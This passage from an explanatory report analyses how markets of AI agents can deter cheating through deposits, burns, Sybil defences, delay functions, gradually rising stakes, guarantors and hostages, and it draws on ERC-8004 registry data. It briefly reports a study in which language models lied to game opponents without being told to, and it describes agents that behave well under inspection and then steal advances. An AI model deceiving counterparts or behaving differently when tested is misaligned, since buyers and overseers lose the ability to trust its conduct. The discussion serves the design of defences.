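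Slashing achieves that only if three conditions hold. First, there must be evidence, such as signed votes for two conflicting versions of the ledger, that identifies at least some of the attackers. Second, honest participants must see this evidence before the attackers can withdraw their deposits. Third, the honest participants must then agree on a corrected ledger, even though the attackers were powerful enough to disrupt the old one.

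Budish and colleagues prove that these requirements limit what any system can do:

- If honest participants may be offline from time to time and attackers control at least half of the resources, no system can reliably punish only the attackers.
- If messages can be delayed without limit and attackers control at least a third, no system can reliably punish them at all.
- If honest participants stay online and there is a known limit on delays, slashing works as long as attackers control less than two thirds of the stake.

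If messages can be delayed indefinitely, attackers can tell two groups of honest participants different things and sell their stakes before the groups compare what they were told. This is why Ethereum makes participants wait a long time before they can withdraw a stake. In the archive's notation, a deposit that the seller can withdraw before the verdict has p = 0.

The argument about offline participants is about identifying who lied. Suppose two equally large groups each confirm their own version of the ledger, and each claims that it never heard from the other. One group is lying, but someone who arrives later can't tell which. Any rule that punishes the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. So p equals f, and slashing again destroys deposits at random.

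Ledgers are an easy case in one way, because a participant that votes for two conflicting versions leaves signed proof. Careless transcription and bad advice leave no such proof. Even the email promise can be checked only with a complete record of what the agent sent.

### Harm without a price or a culprit

A deposit deters only someone who compares the money at risk with the money to gain. Suppose a competitor would pay $10,000 to have the archive's records ruined. With p = 0.5, the deposit would have to be $20,000, and the 1% risk of wrongly losing it would cost an honest seller $200 on average for a job worth $20. There may be no deposit that would deter a saboteur with a political aim, and a large budget does matter here, as it does with burns.

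The person who gains may also not be the one who made the deposit. If a thief tricks an honest operator's agent into sending money to the wrong account, slashing penalizes only the operator. This gives the operator a good reason to protect its agent but doesn't deter the thief.

Some harm is hard to trace. Suppose ten agents worked on a project and one of them inserted a serious error that nobody can trace to it. If the judge slashes one agent at random, the culprit's chance of being slashed (p) and each honest agent's chance (f) are both 0.1. If it slashes all ten, both are 1. Slashing everyone might lead the agents to watch each other, but the nine honest agents would lose as much as the culprit. Similarly, a seller that quietly copied the archive's records and sold them might never be suspected. If the chance of catching it were 1%, the same as the chance of wrongly punishing an honest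 seller, no deposit would help, whatever its size.

A larger deposit can't fix a problem with the evidence, but the buyer can reduce what the agent stands to gain by cheating. Lin and Zhang note that their calculation counts only the computing a cheat saves, and that a worker could also profit by selling what customers type. Their market therefore sends work to outside machines only when the customer has agreed to let strangers read it, and keeps sensitive jobs on trusted machines. The archive could similarly split its $50 job into small batches and pay for each one after checking it, so that a dishonest seller could never take more than a few dollars.

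## Who pays when one operator runs many copies and identities?

In the archive's calculations, each seller is a single party that pays for its own signal and cares about the price. A peacock fits that description because the tail it grows slows it down. The description may not fit an AI agent, whose operator pays for the signal and can run a thousand copies of the agent or register it under a thousand names.

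### The agent spends and the operator pays

Suppose an operator tells its agent to maximize revenue and doesn't mention expenses. If the agent counts each dollar it spends as ten cents, it will spend $10 on compute to take the archive's $8 advance. The operator loses $2, but the archive still loses its $8. If the agent makes 100 such deals a day and the operator checks its accounts once a week, 700 buyers will lose their advances before anyone corrects the agent.

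Write w for the weight an agent gives to a dollar of cost compared with a dollar of revenue. A burn of b keeps out a dishonest agent if w_D × b is at least g, and a trustworthy agent will pay it if w_T × b is no more than V. Some burn does both only if

w_T / w_D ≤ V / g.

The right-hand side is 2.5 in the archive's case. The limit has the same form as the one on computing prices, so an agent that ignores nine tenths of its costs is as hard to deter as one that pays a tenth of the usual price for computing.

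The archive treats a $10 burn as evidence that the seller expects to earn the money back, but an agent that hardly considers costs would burn $10 whatever it expected. Some operators will create the opposite problem by capping what their agents can spend, which Allen and colleagues recommend as a guardrail against misbehaving agents. An honest seller whose operator allows it $5 for signals can't burn $8, however much the job is worth.

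Allen and colleagues also write that AI agents are "less responsive to financial/legal/reputational concerns than humans". They give no measurement, but argue that people pick up unwritten rules over a lifetime. A human lawyer knows that invented citations will ruin a case, for example, while an AI lawyer needs explicit training to avoid them. They conclude that markets should make bad behaviour explicitly costly. This advice makes sense if agents respond poorly to vague consequences, such as a possible lawsuit, but well to a stated price. It would not help with agents that ignore money, because they would ignore a stated price too.

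Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which agents lack. They answer that an agent is a system that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and that they use words like "want" only in this behavioural sense. On that view, a fine matters to an agent if it interferes with the agent's goal. If an agent's goal is to transcribe records, a fine paid by its operator may not interfere with that goal.

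In the theory, though, the sender doesn't need to understand the cost. A weak male with too long a tail leaves fewer offspring whether or not he knows why. Operators could select agents in a similar way, by retiring those that lose money and copying those that earn it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions that work in this indirect way. For agents that are still learning, a designer can subtract a penalty from the training reward. For language-model agents, the designer can reject an output, make the agent try again under tighter constraints, or lower a score that affects its chance of getting valuable transactions. Each sanction requires a person or system to monitor the agents and act on what it finds.

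### Language models in signalling games

Several experiments show how language models respond to payoffs and messages, though in most of them the messages are free.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in two-player games with two possible actions. In the basic version, the model chose an action and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The payoffs followed Matching Pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, so a false message could help the model. In other versions a lie had little or no use, because the players had a shared interest, all payoffs were zero, or the other player had already moved. Each model played each version 144 times.

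All 18 models misrepresented their action in at least some versions without being told to deceive. They generally did so more often when it could help them, and models that scored better on reasoning tests tended to do it more. So the models did respond to payoffs stated in the prompt. Some of them, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 models, are now old, but the link with reasoning ability gives no reason to expect newer models to be more honest.

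Other experiments found less orderly behaviour. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents, running on four small models, each play ten rounds of one of four games. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange a free, non-binding sentence before each round. In one game, Harmony, one action is better whatever the partner does, yet without messages both agents switched every round in 591 of the 600 pairs that used Qwen 2.5. A receiver that behaves this way couldn't infer a seller's plan from a burn, because it doesn't reliably follow its own payoffs.

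In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran 26,880 games with four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents exchanged ordinary sentences, lists of ten numbers with no assigned meaning, or nothing. In single-round games, what an agent did depended on the numbers its partner had produced, but not on random numbers that the experimenters inserted in the same way. Messages changed the payoffs in most games, but the direction varied by model, so a signal that one model's agent reads correctly may mislead another's.

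*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives some evidence against the claim that agents care little about reputation. Its agents decided whether to donate to each other and then passed on judgments of how others had behaved. Many models cooperated at high rates, and donors reasoned that generosity now would bring better treatment later. When yes-or-no signals replaced written gossip, cooperation fell from 69% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 94% to 81% for Llama 4 Maverick, while other models stayed above 90%. Most models also cooperated much less when the agents had no shared convention for what the signals meant.

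In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents repeated a human study in which the signal does cost the sender money. An agent watched another player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. A new agent, the chooser, then decided how much money to send to the first agent. The experimenters tripled that money, and the first agent decided how much to return. In the original study, people trusted punishers more, and punishers did return a larger share.

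With a basic prompt, every agent punished, so punishing revealed nothing about any of them (a pooling outcome). This changed only when the researchers gave the agents different personalities. Even then, choosers sent similar amounts to punishers and non-punishers. After the researchers added a step that asked choosers what kind of person their partner was, choosers sent punishers 22% more. Agents punished significantly less often when they knew that choosers wouldn't find out, though many still punished.

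This is the closest of these experiments to the archive's problem, but it doesn't show that agents judge a signal by its cost. Punishing always cost $2, so the choosers may have been responding to the punishment itself rather than the expense. The money existed only in the game, so no operator paid for the punishment. Cross and colleagues also kept adding steps to the prompt until the agents reproduced the human results. That is a sensible way to simulate people, but it is weak evidence about how an agent behaves when nobody has prompted it to think about its partner. A direct test would vary the cost to honest agents separately from the cost of cheating, as the Budapest experiment with students did, and take the money from a budget that the agent needs for its task.

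### One marker, many copies

A marker is anything that proves an agent has paid for a signal, such as a puzzle solution or a receipt for a deposit. An operator can copy a marker as easily as it copies the agent. If it spends c on one marker and m copies of the agent each show it to a different buyer, the cost per deal is c/m. A $10 burn shared by 20 copies costs 50 cents per deal. If each copy took an $8 advance, together they would collect $160.

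Honest operators save money in the same way, so sharing a marker doesn't by itself make it useless. If an honest seller uses a marker with m_T buyers and a cheat uses one with m_D, the marker has to cost at most m_T × V and at least m_D × g. Such a price exists if m_D / m_T is at most V / g, which is 2.5. But an honest seller can take on only as many buyers as it can serve, while a cheat does no work and can take on as many as it finds before the first victim complains.

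How a buyer should respond to a marker depends on what the marker covers. Most systems tie a marker to a cryptographic key, a secret that lets its holder sign messages so that others can check the signature, but an operator can give the same key to all its copies. If one copy cheats, buyers who hear about it in time can stop trusting the others that share its key.

In ERC-8004, an identity can also change hands, because it is a token that its owner can transfer. Clients' feedback is attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token presumably gets the feedback too, and a cheat may end up with a marker that an honest seller paid for.

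A marker tied to the agent's code can show what program the copies run, but not how many copies there are. Allen and colleagues describe secure hardware that can certify which program is running inside it, and they suggest that a language model in such hardware could audit an agent's private code. The audit applies to any program with the same hash, so a thousand copies can share one audit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about the code without revealing the code, also don't show that the agent the buyer is dealing with is running that code.

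The archive can do better by putting its own name into the puzzle, as Hashcash did with the recipient's address. A solution is then useless to any other buyer. The archive could also include a fresh number for each batch, so that every batch needs a new solution. The table compares these choices for a seller that earns $1 per batch with a 95% chance of another batch, and for a cheat that takes an $8 advance from each buyer.

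| What one marker covers | Honest seller's gain | Cheat's gain | Burns that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer: both sellers have 10 | $200 | $80 | $80 to $200 |
| Every buyer: honest seller has 10, cheat finds 100 | $200 | $800 | none |
| All batches for one buyer | $20 | $8 | $8 to $20 |
| One batch | $1 | $8 | none |

A marker should cover enough that an honest seller can afford it, but not so much that a cheat can reuse it cheaply. For a burn, that means covering the seller's whole relationship with one buyer.

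An honest seller gets its deposit back after each batch and can reuse it, so the deposit can cover a single batch. If the judge catches half of all cheats and wrongly punishes 1% of honest sellers, a $16 deposit deters theft of the $8 advance. It costs an honest seller about 18 cents per batch, which the seller can pay out of its $1 profit.

Gatta and colleagues describe a related Ethereum proposal from February 2026, ERC-8183, in which a client puts the payment for a task into escrow and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. Because the seller gets no advance to disappear with, it gains nothing by running extra copies. However, an honest seller has to trust the evaluator to release the payment.

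### Many names for one operator

When copies share a key, others can at least tell that they belong together. In a Sybil attack, one operator uses identities that look unrelated. The computer scientist John Douceur described the attack in 2002, and Gupta and colleagues credit him with proposing resource burning as a defence.

A flat fee for each identity deters small frauds. If ten honest sellers and one cheat apply for a job and the archive picks one at random, the cheat has a one in eleven chance. The cheat could raise that to 90% by applying under 90 names, but at $10 a name this would cost $900 for a chance at $8.

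The fee fails when an operator gains from controlling many identities together, because that gain depends on the value of the whole market, and a fee high enough to deter the operator can exceed what one identity is worth to an honest seller. Suppose a market of 1,000 honest sellers settles disputes by a vote of its members, and each identity costs $10. An operator can buy a majority for about $10,000. If controlling the verdicts is worth $100,000 to the operator, the fee would have to be about $100 to deter it, and an honest seller that gains $20 from membership would not pay that.

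Raising the fee also drives out honest members who would have helped outvote the attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 honest sellers, and membership is worth $20 to half of them and $200 to the other half. If the fee rises from $10 to $100, the first half leave, and the operator needs only about 500 identities instead of about 1,000. The tenfold increase in the fee makes the attack only five times as expensive.

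### The square-root result

A flat fee also requires honest members to keep burning resources even when nobody is attacking. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) starts from this drawback and examines whether honest members can burn fewer resources than the attacker in a system that people constantly join and leave.

Gupta and colleagues report that they can. The defences require every newcomer to solve an entry puzzle. From time to time, the system also makes every member solve a small puzzle and removes those that don't. This second step, a purge, is necessary because an attacker's identities would otherwise pile up.

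Suppose J honest members join per hour, an attacker spends A units of computing per hour, and the entry puzzle costs x units. The attacker can then add A/x identities per hour, which it abandons at the next purge instead of paying to keep them. If a system with n members holds a purge after every n arrivals and each purge puzzle costs 1 unit, purges cost about 1 unit per arrival. Honest members therefore spend, per hour,

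J × x + (J + A/x).

A high entry price makes honest newcomers pay more, while a low one lets in more fake identities and forces more purges. If honest newcomers join at rate J and the attacker spends at rate A, the total cost of entry and purges is lowest when the entry price is x = √(A/J), where it equals 2√(AJ) + J. One way to reach that price is to charge more as arrivals rise above their normal rate. If the attacker brings in ten times as many newcomers as usual, the price is 10 units.

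The table shows the result for 100 honest newcomers per hour, with a minimum entry price of 1 unit.

| Attacker spends per hour | Honest members spend if the entry price stays at 1 | Honest members spend if the price follows the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 | 20,100 |

When the attacker spends 100 times as much, honest members with an adjustable price spend only about ten times as much.

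Gupta and colleagues' survey reports this square-root growth as proved for the general problem of limiting fake identities, although its summary table labels the result "conjectured". The proof assumes that the arrival rate of honest newcomers changes by no more than a constant factor from one period to the next and is fairly steady within each period. According to the survey, data from real systems support both assumptions. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) proves that no defence in a large class can do better than the square root, even one that knows exactly how many honest and fake identities are arriving. Whether a defence outside that class could do better is an open question.

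In their survey, Gupta and colleagues conjecture that nearly the same formula holds for distributed hash tables, which are peer-to-peer storage networks. For fake reviews, they expect honest users' spending to grow with the two-thirds power of the attacker's. They base this on a preliminary analysis in which a classifier flags likely spam and the resources required to post rise with the amount flagged. If the attacker spends 1,000,000 units, the two-thirds power is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root.

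Agent markets may not satisfy the assumptions behind the proof. A platform can register thousands of agents in a day, so honest arrivals may come in bursts. ERC-8004's registry on Ethereum recorded over 13,000 registrations on its launch day and about 19,000 in the following three and a half months. A defence that made joining harder as the rate of arrival rose would have treated launch day as an attack. But purges suit agents better than people. Gupta and colleagues point out that a review site can't challenge all its users at once because many are offline, whereas an agent can stay online all day.

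The result also measures costs in units of computing, not dollars. Suppose honest members pay $0.01 a unit and the attacker pays $0.0001. An attack of 10,000 units an hour then costs the attacker $1 an hour and honest members $21. Under a flat entry price, honest members would always pay at least 100 times as much as the attacker. Under the adjustable price, the attacker pays more than they do once it spends over about $400 an hour, because their costs grow roughly with the square root of its spending.

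The defence only keeps the attacker's share of identities roughly in line with its share of the computing power, and the attacker remains. Like Bitcoin's puzzles, the defence can therefore protect a vote but not the archive's choice of a single seller.

### What happened in a real registry

ERC-8004 shows what happens when identities and ratings cost almost nothing. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within a week. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on all three up to 13 May.

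| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers the researchers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

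The three registries held 173,473 identities, most of them placeholders. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, but a wallet with many identities doesn't always belong to an attacker. For example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner or an operator the owner has authorised. The owner can get round this by putting a little money in a new wallet and rating the agent from there. Reviewers don't need to have hired the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 normally uses.

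The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, and ratings can be almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − n × m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to 0–100, one perfect score would raise the median agent's average to 90.

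Faking a good rating costs at most about 5.5 cents on a typical day, while gaining the archive's trust is worth $8. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a reputation's level from its maturity, or how much evidence supports it, and a careful buyer might insist that both be high. But a thousand fake ratings on Base would cost about $2.70, which is still less than the $8 gain.

The researchers identified Sybils by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's wallet and flagging groups of reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet. A shared source suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, because a cryptocurrency exchange or a platform that pays its users' first fees could also fund strangers' wallets. The method would miss an operator that funded each wallet from a separate source. In the largest groups, reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels,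 which looks more like a program than independent customers.

Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers didn't establish whether any buyer lost money by relying on the scores. The median payments at stake on Base were only $0.70 per agent, but that is 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

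ERC-8004's Validation Registry would record the stake-backed checks meant for high-stakes jobs. The researchers found no confirmed deployment of it on the chains' main networks by 13 May, though the part of the standard that is cheap to use had filled up with ratings.

### Making fake records expensive

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but an attacker could still shift it by adding about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, so five fakes would usually be enough, costing about 1.4 cents in total.

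The recommendation to accept ratings only from clients that can prove a payment would help more, but a fake rating would cost an operator only the money that leaves its control, such as a fee to the market. An operator with two wallets can hire its own agent for $100, leave a perfect rating, and keep the $100 apart from any fee. If the market charges 1% on every sale, a fake record of $800 in sales costs $8, which is just enough to deter a cheat that wants one $8 advance. An honest seller pays the same fee on sales it would make anyway, so its record costs nothing extra.

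That makes a sales record a good signal by the standard of Zahavi's critics, because cheating is expensive and honest sellers pay almost nothing. But as with a deposit, buyers should require a larger record from a seller with more advances outstanding. An honest newcomer also has no sales to show, so it still has to pay some kind of entry dues.

The researchers also want the registry to limit influence per operator instead of per address, either by grouping wallets with a common source of funds or by requiring proof of identity. The first method would catch careless operators, but others could fund their wallets through separate routes. The second would work better, but it would sacrifice the open access that the standard is meant to provide. Allen and colleagues see the same conflict in reputation systems generally, since many ways of making them practical amount to setting up a trusted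 authority.

Even proof of identity works only if there is an operator to identify. Allen and colleagues discuss agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and pay for their own servers, and they ask who the operator would be if no person directs the transactions. An agent like that would bear the burden of its own signals, as a peacock does, because it could no longer use the money it burned to stay online. But a court would have nobody to pursue if the agent cheated, and the agent could still copy itself.

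## Which costs stay high for an agent with a large budget?

A big operator can buy computing at a discount and share one signal among many copies of an agent, but it can't shorten a waiting period. A buyer might therefore ask a new seller to wait instead of asking it to spend. The buyer could also start with small jobs, require an outsider to guarantee the seller's conduct, or hold something that only the seller values. These requirements are harder to get around with money than a demand for computing, but they don't necessarily burden cheats more than honest sellers.

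### Making newcomers wait

Some computations have to run one step after another because each step needs the output of the one before. If a program hashes a text, hashes the result, and repeats this billions of times, a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. Extra processors do speed up an ordinary proof-of-work puzzle, because each can try different nonces.

Anyone checking the result of repeated hashing has to repeat the whole computation. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines a function that takes a set number of steps to compute and has only one valid answer for each input, but lets others check that answer quickly. Such a function can protect a lottery that draws its random number from stock prices. Without it, a trader could work out which small price changes would win and trade to cause them just before the market closes. If the lottery first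 puts the prices through an hour-long delay function, the trader can't work out the result in time.

The archive could give each new seller an input containing the seller's name and ask for a result that takes a month to compute. Extra processors wouldn't help a rich cheat much, but faster ones would. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) uses overclocking records to arrive at 10 as a reasonable estimate of how many times faster an attacker's own hardware might be than commercial machines. A cheat with such hardware would finish in three days, so the archive would have to make everyone else wait ten months to make the cheat wait one. This advantage is still much smaller than with hash puzzles, where a cheat can use a thousand machines at once. It may grow, because cryptographers have found that parallel computing can shorten the calculation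 behind several practical delay functions.

A minimum age for identities imposes a similar wait without any computing. The archive could refuse sellers that registered less than a month ago, provided it trusts the registry's dates. A delay function removes the need for that trust, but Boneh and colleagues warn that it is a fragile way to measure time. In their example, people who have withdrawn their money from a blockchain secured by deposits collude to write a false history of the ledger. A delay computation that has been running on the true history can show that that history is older. But if the colluders' hardware is ten times faster, they can make the false history look older once they have run their own computation for more than a tenth as long. Similarly, a seller with that hardware could make a year-old name look nearly ten years old.

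Even a wait that nobody can shorten does little to distinguish honest sellers from cheats. At 5% interest a year, a month's delay costs an honest seller about 8 cents of its $20 gain and a cheat about 3 cents of its $8 gain. The delay shrinks both gains by the same proportion, so a cheat that is willing to wait still profits. Delays deter only cheats in a hurry, such as someone using stolen machines that the owner will soon recover.

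A waiting period deters cheating more when a cheat has to repeat it. Suppose buyers like the archive offer each seller one batch a week. An honest seller waits once and then earns $1 a week, while a cheat needs a new name after every theft. If names have to be seven weeks old, the cheat can steal $8 once every eight weeks, which also averages $1 a week. With a longer wait, honest work earns more than stealing.

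A cheat can avoid waiting between thefts by preparing several names in parallel. With eight names registered a week apart, it can steal every week. A delay therefore postpones the first theft but doesn't limit how many follow. If the delay comes from a delay function, each name needs its own processor. At one cent an hour, a month of computing costs $7.20, so the delay also works as a burn, though an operator with cheap machines pays less. If the rule is a minimum age, an extra name costs only the registration fee, and the placeholder identities that fill the ERC-8004 registries are all getting older at no further cost.

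### Starting with small jobs

The archive could give a new seller small jobs instead of leaving it idle, and raise the limit as it delivers. Firms do this with unfamiliar suppliers. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models a firm in a developed country that places a trial order with a supplier in a poorer one to learn whether the supplier can do the work. Small jobs can also limit how much a dishonest supplier takes, but only if the jobs don't grow too fast.

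Hua and Watson (2022) analyse that problem in *Starting small in project choice*. In each period, a principal (here the archive) sets a stake α between 0 and 1, and an agent (here the seller) cooperates or betrays. Cooperation earns the seller α × Δ and leads to another period. Betrayal earns it α × x and ends the relationship. Only the seller knows x. The seller values each period's payoff at δ times that of the period before, so cooperating forever at full stakes is worth Δ / (1 − δ). With a $1 profit per batch (Δ) and a 95% chance of another batch (δ), this is $20, the archive's V. A seller is a good type if its x is at most this amount, and a bad type otherwise.

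Take the $50 advance, which no equal burn could protect, and a cheat that would keep all of it, so that x is $50. The archive starts with a tenth of a full batch and a $5 advance. The cheat is indifferent between stealing this advance and stealing the next one if

α_k × x = α_k × Δ + δ × α_(k+1) × x,

where α_k is the stake in batch k. The left side is the gain from stealing now. The right side is the profit on this batch plus the 95% chance of being there to steal the next advance. Rearranged, each stake is (x − Δ) / (δx) times the one before, which is 49 / 47.5 = 1.0316. The archive can therefore raise the advance by about 3.16% per batch.

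| Batch | Advance | Honest seller's profit on the batch | Chance that the relationship lasts this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $0.10 | 100% |
| 11 | $6.82 | $0.14 | 60% |
| 26 | $10.88 | $0.22 | 28% |
| 51 | $23.66 | $0.47 | 8% |
| 76 | $50.00 | $1.00 | 2% |

On this schedule the cheat expects $5 in total whether it steals the first advance or a later one. If the advance rose by 5% per batch, the cheat would do better to wait until the advance was close to $50, for an expected total of about $8.90. If it rose by 2%, the cheat would take the first $5 and leave.

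Few relationships last long enough to reach full-sized batches, so the protection cuts an honest seller's expected earnings from $20 to about $4.30, or by 78%. It cuts a cheat's from $50 to $5, or by 90%. The schedule therefore hurts cheats only slightly more in percentage terms, and it mainly limits what each one can take. Friedman and Resnick found low starting stakes less efficient than entry dues, but dues high enough to deter a $50 theft would drive away sellers that expect to earn $20.

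The sellers that would gain least from cheating are the hardest to expose early. One that could keep only $25 of the advance would wait to cheat unless the limit rose by less than about 1.05% per batch, because its profits from good work are large compared with what it could steal. It would deliver good work while it waited. Hua and Watson prove more generally that a type that gains more from betrayal never betrays later than one that gains less.

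The archive would also be tempted to abandon its schedule. If every cheat stole the first advance, the archive would know after one batch that the remaining sellers were honest, and would want to jump straight to $50. A cheat that expected this would deliver one small batch and then take the $50. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the principal never wants to change partway through. As the periods become very short, these converge on one schedule, in which the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum. This schedule makes cooperation possible whatever the mix of honest agents and cheats. Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds the same when both partners are unsure of each other. An archive whose buyer is a program could publish its schedule and build it into the code, which should be easier to stick to than a manager's resolve to follow it.

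Hua and Watson also review laboratory experiments. In one, people who could choose the stakes of a two-round prisoner's dilemma started small to cooperate. In another, players who knew very little about each other built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes. Hua and Watson review no comparable test with AI agents.

A large budget doesn't help a cheat move up the schedule with any one buyer, but it lets the cheat deal with many buyers. Using a thousand names, it could take $5 from each of a thousand buyers. Speed also helps the cheat. Waiting is normally risky because the relationship might end first, but that is unlikely to happen in a single afternoon. If an agent can finish 75 small batches by evening, the archive should raise the agent's limit by the week instead of by the batch.

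Starting with small jobs also works only if the possible harm grows with the size of the job. A seller that needs access to the whole archive to transcribe one page can copy all of it on the first day. An operator can also build a good record with a careful model, then switch to a different model under the same name.

### Guarantors and insurers

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that contracts and courts fail for AI agents because nobody can sue an agent, and termination is the only meaningful consequence it faces for a breach. It proposes using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment in escrow until the seller submits cryptographic proof that it finished the job, but no such proof can show that a transcription was done carefully.

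A surety is a person or company that promises to pay the buyer if the seller fails, and it can be sued. An insurer can play a similar role. Both rely on underwriting, which *Quantifying Trust* (2026) defines as evaluating, pricing and taking on a risk in exchange for payment.

Suppose the archive insists on a guarantee for its $50 advance, and a trustworthy seller fails 1% of the time. Guaranteeing that seller costs an underwriter 50 cents on average, while guaranteeing a seller who is certain to cheat costs $50. If the underwriter could tell them apart and charged each seller what its guarantee costs, it would create a differential cost. Honest sellers would pay 50 cents, and cheats would gain nothing from buying a guarantee.

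If the underwriter can't tell honest sellers from cheats and half of the applicants are cheats, it has to charge everyone about $25.25. An honest seller won't pay that for a $20 job, so only cheats apply, which economists call adverse selection. An underwriter with partial knowledge of who will cheat has to do more than adjust its price, because a cheat that it thinks is 60% likely to steal would pay about $30 and steal $50. It also has to turn some applicants away or be able to recover its losses from those who cheat.

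It could, for example, charge for an inspection and guarantee only sellers that pass. Let the inspection pass 95% of honest sellers and 10% of cheats. Leaving out the small premium, a cheat expects 0.1 × $50 = $5 from applying, and an honest seller expects 0.95 × $20 = $19. Any non-refundable inspection fee between $5 and $19 separates them. Such a fee exists if

(chance that a cheat passes) / (chance that an honest seller passes) ≤ V / g.

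This is the same limit that applies to the judge's errors with staked deposits, except that the check now comes before the job. A rich cheat gains nothing on average by applying repeatedly, since ten attempts cost $50 and bring one pass on average, worth $50. But it could pay once to build an agent that passes every time and then copy it. The copies would all pass, so the inspection could no longer distinguish cheats from honest agents.

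So it matters what an underwriter can observe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, say that insurers should ask about an agent's safeguards and about how well its operator understands and governs AI. They also want insurers to run or require performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and to use the scores when setting prices. They argue that past claims are a poor guide because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have an interest in this market. Yet they report that most insurance of agents today is "silent", meaning that older policies happen to cover agents although insurers never priced the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance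 market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Other proposals have the underwriter watch the agent at work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes deriving the loss figures for an insurance contract from the agent's recorded behaviour, its work setting and its customers' exposure. Despite its title, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a staked deposit rather than an outside guarantee, because the agent's own provider funds the reserve that pays claims. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) also applies bonds to harms that money can compensate.

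Records and tests are better evidence of reliability than of good faith. An agent that leaks data or invents quotations will probably do so in a test, but one whose operator plans to steal can behave perfectly until the $50 arrives. The operator can also change the agent's instructions after the inspection. Keeping the records on a blockchain doesn't help either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a ledger can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or whether its use of a tool is safe.

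An underwriter can observe an agent's operator more easily than the agent's intentions. It can ask for a legal name, accounts and a claims history, and it can require the operator to repay any claim. It has reason to check carefully because it loses money when it is wrong. *Quantifying Trust* adds collateral, which reduces the underwriter's loss. With $30 of collateral behind a $50 guarantee, a theft costs the underwriter $20. An identifiable operator with assets then pays for its own cheating, however rich it is. This requires the identification that open agent markets try to avoid, though only the underwriter needs to know who the operator is.

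The guarantee also works only if the guarantor can pay. Trout and colleagues note that over 80% of deployments of the large models behind agents depend on three providers. Suppose an underwriter guarantees 1,000 advances of $50 and collects 50 cents for each. If the sellers fail independently, about ten fail and the $500 of premiums covers the losses. If all of them run on one model and a fault makes them fail on the same day, the underwriter owes $50,000. A dishonest operator could also set up a guarantor with no money behind it, so the archive still has to judge the guarantors, but only a few of them instead of thousands of sellers.

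### Hostages

A hostage, in this sense, is an asset that its owner values highly but is worth little to anyone else. The economist Oliver Williamson used the idea in 1983 to explain how firms protect agreements without relying on courts. This low value matters because a buyer that stands to receive a seller's deposit has a reason to accuse honest sellers. If the archive instead held something worth $100 to the seller and $2 to everyone else, it would gain only $2 from a false accusation and would lose a good supplier.

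*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, describes how a hostage can bind the party that posts it and so give the other party a reason to trust. A hostage can also act as a signal and compensate for a loss. But a hostage that is worthless to the archive can't compensate it for the $50 it would lose if a seller stole the money and gave up the hostage.

An AI operator has few good hostages to offer because much of what it owns is information. It could hand over its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its agent's accumulated memory, but it would keep a copy, so a threat to destroy them would not deter it. Publishing the weights would hurt the operator more, but competitors would pay for them, so whoever held them would have a reason to sell.

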